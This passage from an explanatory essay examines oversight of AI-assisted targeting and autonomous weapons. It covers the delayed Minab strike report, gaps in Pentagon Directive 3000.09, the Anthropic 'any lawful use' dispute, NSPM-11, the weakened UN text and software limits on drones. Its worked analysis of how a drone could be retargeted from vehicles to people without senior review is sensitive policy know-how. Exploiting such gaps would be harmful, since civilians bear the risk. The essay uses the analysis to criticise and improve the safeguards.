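American forces normally assess a strike in three phases. Within a week, they had completed the first two for Minab, which showed that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that no one had ordered this phase by early July, and that its absence was unprecedented for such a notable strike. They thought leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment. A year earlier, the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had destroyed Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation replaced the third phase and that the two could not run together, but one of Cohen's sources disputed this.

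An officer from outside Central Command led the formal investigation and submitted a first draft of the report in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report back until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike in less than a month, and it admitted the Vincennes crew's mistake the month after they shot down the airliner.

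According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also let only a handful of officers read the investigators' interviews with people involved in the strike, while other commanders were still attacking targets in Iran. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk with AI in targeting is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

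## Rules that tie autonomous weapons to approved uses

People approved the targets in Gaza and at Minab, so neither case tested the rules for machines that choose targets themselves. The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order that Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed in November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (25 January 2023), ties the approval of an autonomous weapon to the targets and settings its developers had in mind. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but no new version had appeared in public by early December.

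### What the directive requires

The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons and for semi-autonomous ones, whose operators select the targets. It bans no particular weapon, as a Pentagon official pointed out to Breaking Defense (2023), and it does not apply to mines or to software such as Maven that is not itself a weapon. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits.

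The directive's best-known clause requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sends a drone into a chosen area, knowing what it is built to attack, may have exercised enough judgment.

Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", not eliminating them, since that would require never firing the weapon. If engineers later change the weapon, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. Officials must also watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing, but that clause does not mention new targets.

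A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area, although both strongly affect the risk to civilians, so a long search over a large area can satisfy this clause if the commander intended it. Suppose a drone's software wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles as military, and two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre of the search area. In half an hour over five square kilometres, the drone would encounter about five civilian vehicles and have a 5% chance of flagging at least one. In four hours over 50 square kilometres, it would encounter about 400 and have a 98% chance of flagging at least one if it found no real target first.

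Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need a second approval before troops receive them, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to "non-targets", and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

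Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that are not meant to work autonomously in any mode;
- defences of bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them;
- supervised defences of drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions cover only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons has no such restriction.

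The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or say when a waiver expires. The separate duties to test the weapon and obey the law of war still apply, but troops could receive the weapon before senior officials had checked that anyone had met them.

### A drone approved against vehicles

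Suppose the Pentagon approved a small drone for attacking military vehicles, and a brigade now wants to use it against soldiers on foot. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, so the law of war does not rule this out. The brigade may need a new senior review, depending on how the Pentagon approved the drone and what changes for the new use.

The most relevant clause requires a new review for a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon if its "intended target sets" differ so much from the original ones that the earlier approval doesn't cover them. People differ greatly from vehicles in ways that affect the software, since they are smaller, look less alike, and may be civilians, wounded or trying to surrender.

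| How the drone was approved | What changes | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, against vehicles | Engineers add software that recognises people | Yes |
| Autonomous, against vehicles | A commander uses a setting for people that the software already had | Probably, but the text is unclear |
| Exempt, as a supervised defence against equipment | A commander sets it to attack people | Yes |
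| Exempt, as semi-autonomous | The operator marks a person instead of a vehicle | No |
| Exempt, as semi-autonomous | The drone now searches for people itself | Yes |

The case is unclear because the clause on target sets applies to modified weapons, and a commander could argue that using an existing setting modifies nothing. But other clauses forbid the new use. Commanders must use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval, and make sure that nobody employs a weapon outside the four exemptions "without specific approval". An approval for vehicles is hard to read as a specific approval for people. These clauses still depend on the commander recognising that the use is new. The flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs review starts only when someone proposes the weapon for development or fielding, and the new use requires no such proposal.

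The largest gap is in the fourth row, because a drone whose operator marks each target can move from vehicles to people without any senior review. The change might not trigger a legal review either, since the directive requires one for an acquisition or modification, and the operator hasn't changed the weapon. That leaves the rules of engagement as the main control. This is defensible if a person really chooses each target, since an infantryman with a rifle doesn't need an under secretary's approval either. But human selection doesn't prevent abuse, since the Russian operators around Kherson also chose each of their victims.

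The border between the two categories also depends on intention. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), a commentary on the site Just Security, points out that some weapons in this category could technically act autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them there. A unit could therefore make the change in the last row of the table without an engineer. However, the directive does not allow an operator to "select" a whole class of targets. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. By analogy, an operator could select the squad in a certain trench, but not every armed man in a district.

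The directive treats a new setting like a new target, because a change to the weapon's "intended operational environments" can also require a review. It does much less about a lower threshold for firing. If engineers reset the software to attack on weaker evidence, that could count as a change to its algorithms, but the senior reviewers have no role when a commander decides to accept more civilian deaths, because the weapon itself has not changed.

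### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

AI suppliers could impose their own limits through contracts. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The order also implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

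Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

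The government had a serious argument that a supplier able to veto military operations has a power nobody gave it, because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs a software company. Anthropic's supporters could answer that a company may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, as Google did in 2018 when it left Project Maven.

"Any lawful use" is a much weaker limit than "approved use". Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a law, so a use that breaks it, such as sending the drone from the example against infantry without a review, may still be lawful. The government also makes the first judgment about what is lawful, and most outside experts rejected its conclusion about the boat strikes.

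### The June memorandum and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which turned much of the government's position in the Anthropic dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

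The memorandum's safeguards require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and hold commanders accountable for obeying the law. It also requires "robustness", which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is sensible because war rarely matches test conditions, but a commander who hears that a system is robust in this sense may worry less about using it where nobody has tested it.

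The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year after that. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report that cites The Washington Post. There was still no public sign of one in early December, so nobody outside the government can say what it will change or whether officials have already finished it. Part of the new policy may stay secret, since the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. Congress may find out before the public, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

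If a revision removed the phrase "intended target sets", a new kind of target would need a senior review only if the weapon's algorithms, mission, setting or expected countermeasures also changed substantially. If it removed the word "materiel", supervised defences could fire at people under an exemption meant for missiles and drones.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the deadline. In a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he argued that weaker tests and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in allied countries. An ally might then restrict American bases or overflights, so an enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily approved weapon into causing such an incident. Officers who dislike outside limits may take this argument seriously because it rests on American military interests.

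The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The full Senate and the House would still have to agree before the rules became law. But a statute would be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. The Senate gave President Ford's order on tear gas similar protection.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, which would put it on the same level as Central Command. It is meant to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology (Oliverio, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Each of the armed services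 will also set up its own command to supply it (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing the new command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

The new command could increase or reduce mission creep. Directive 3000.09 makes combatant commanders responsible for keeping weapons within their approved uses. A commander whose job is to spread autonomous weapons quickly would have a strong incentive to interpret those approvals broadly. But a specialised staff would probably know better than a regional headquarters what each weapon was tested for, and could keep one set of records for all of them. The effect depends largely on whether the officials who review the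 weapons stay outside the command.

### The Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The ICRC's proposed rules would leave commanders less discretion. Since 2021 it has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit the time, area and number of attacks by other autonomous weapons, and restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars. This would exclude a civilian lorry temporarily carrying troops. Under these rules, the drone from the example could not search for infantry by itself, even if a review approved it.

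In 2023 the UN expert group concluded that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

The expert group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September, with the support of 128 states (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). The United States and Russia had weakened the text beforehand. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Over roughly 15 hours behind closed doors, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that the weapons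 work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes.

Read strictly, the verification provision would have ruled out any weapon that finds and attacks a target without further human action, which may be why two countries developing such weapons opposed it. It would also have supported a check on target lists like those in Gaza, but it would not have guaranteed a good check, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name can say that he has verified it.

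According to Xinhua's report, several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those dropped from the UN text. American diplomats therefore opposed at the UN some of what the Pentagon still requires. The Pentagon can amend or waive its own directive but could not do the same with a treaty, which makes the two positions less contradictory than they look.

Governments interpret even the remaining references to human control differently. Turkey said that the references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript.

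In November the parties to the 1980 Convention met in Geneva to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" on the last. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that talks will continue until 2028.

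Because the Convention works by consensus, a single government can block a treaty there. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. The United States and Russia never joined that ban and would probably stay out of this treaty too. A treaty without them could still influence what other armies buy, but it would not bind two of the countries most likely to use the weapons.

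### The case for speed and the case for fixed limits

In Ukraine, a new jammer can make a drone model useless within weeks. A weapon that needs three senior approvals before development and three more before fielding may reach the troops too late, and soldiers may die while they wait for it. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, who said in October 2026 that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". NSPM-11 contains a similar criticism of earlier administrations and states that rivals are fielding autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight.

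Fixed limits also suit some situations badly. A one-hour limit is far too long over a road full of refugees, and too short for a weapon waiting for warships in an empty sea. Commanders on the spot know things that diplomats in Geneva cannot, and they already have a legal duty to take every feasible precaution.

But discretion protects civilians only if the commander has the time and information to use it well, and wants to. The Russian commanders around Kherson evidently did not want to, and the American officers who reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike were in a hurry. A fixed limit is most useful in such situations because it applies without anyone having to make a careful decision under pressure.

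Speed is also a better argument for some changes than for others. An update that helps a drone navigate through jamming does not change whom it can kill. The directive can still require a full senior review when the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially, and critics could fairly ask the Pentagon to drop that requirement. Speed is a weaker argument for adding people to the target list, which happens less often and can kill many more civilians. A few weeks of testing would probably reveal problems that a unit would otherwise discover while operating among civilians. In an emergency, the deputy secretary can already waive the senior review.

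It may therefore be best to fix the limits that decide who is at risk, such as a ban on attacking people or operating in towns, and leave timing and tactics to commanders. A ban on attacking people would not satisfy an army whose enemy sends infantry forward in small groups and has few vehicles left to target. That army could still use drones against the infantry if an operator chose each target, but it would lose some of those drones to jamming.

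### What a limit in software can enforce

Engineers can build many of these limits into the weapon. A geographical limit can keep the warhead unarmed outside certain coordinates, a timer can end the search, and a locked target list can exclude people. Such limits work well against accidents and against misuse by subordinates. An operator who forgets a written order still cannot arm a drone outside its permitted area. The coded locks on nuclear weapons work the same way.

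The directive requires protection against tampering, but only to keep out people who lack authorization. A commander with the authority to change the target list can have a programmer change it, and the weapon will then follow the new list as strictly as the old one. The directive even requires tests to confirm that autonomous software "can be rapidly reprogrammed". Engineers need that ability to fix faults quickly, but it would also let them switch a drone's targets from vehicles to people overnight.

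A limit on a weapon's use can survive a loosening of policy if someone outside the chain of command controls access to the weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission's custody of bomb cores came close to this arrangement, although the Commission still answered to the president. A supplier could have similar control over an AI system, but NSPM-11 rules that out. This part of the memorandum is understandable, because no army would want a company to be able to switch off its weapons during a battle. It is less clear how the policy applies to a restriction that a company builds into a model before delivery, such as training it to refuse certain tasks. An official could argue that such a restriction also lets the company "prevent use" of the system.

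Software can still make a change of policy harder to hide. If every change to the target list requires two named officers and leaves a record that nobody can delete, investigators can later establish who made the change and when. The UN investigators in Libya had no such record for the Kargu-2. The directive requires weapons technology to be "auditable", but only by "relevant personnel", who may all work for the authority that made the change. The Pentagon has kept its own report on Minab from the public for months. Records would be more useful if the inspector general or the defence committees in Congress received copies automatically.

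Physical limits on a weapon are the hardest to remove by order. The Harpy has no sensor that could find people, so a commander who wanted to target them would have to wait for a factory to build a new model, which would need a new review under the American directive. Most small drones already carry a camera that can show a person as easily as a tank, so their limits have to be in the software or the orders.
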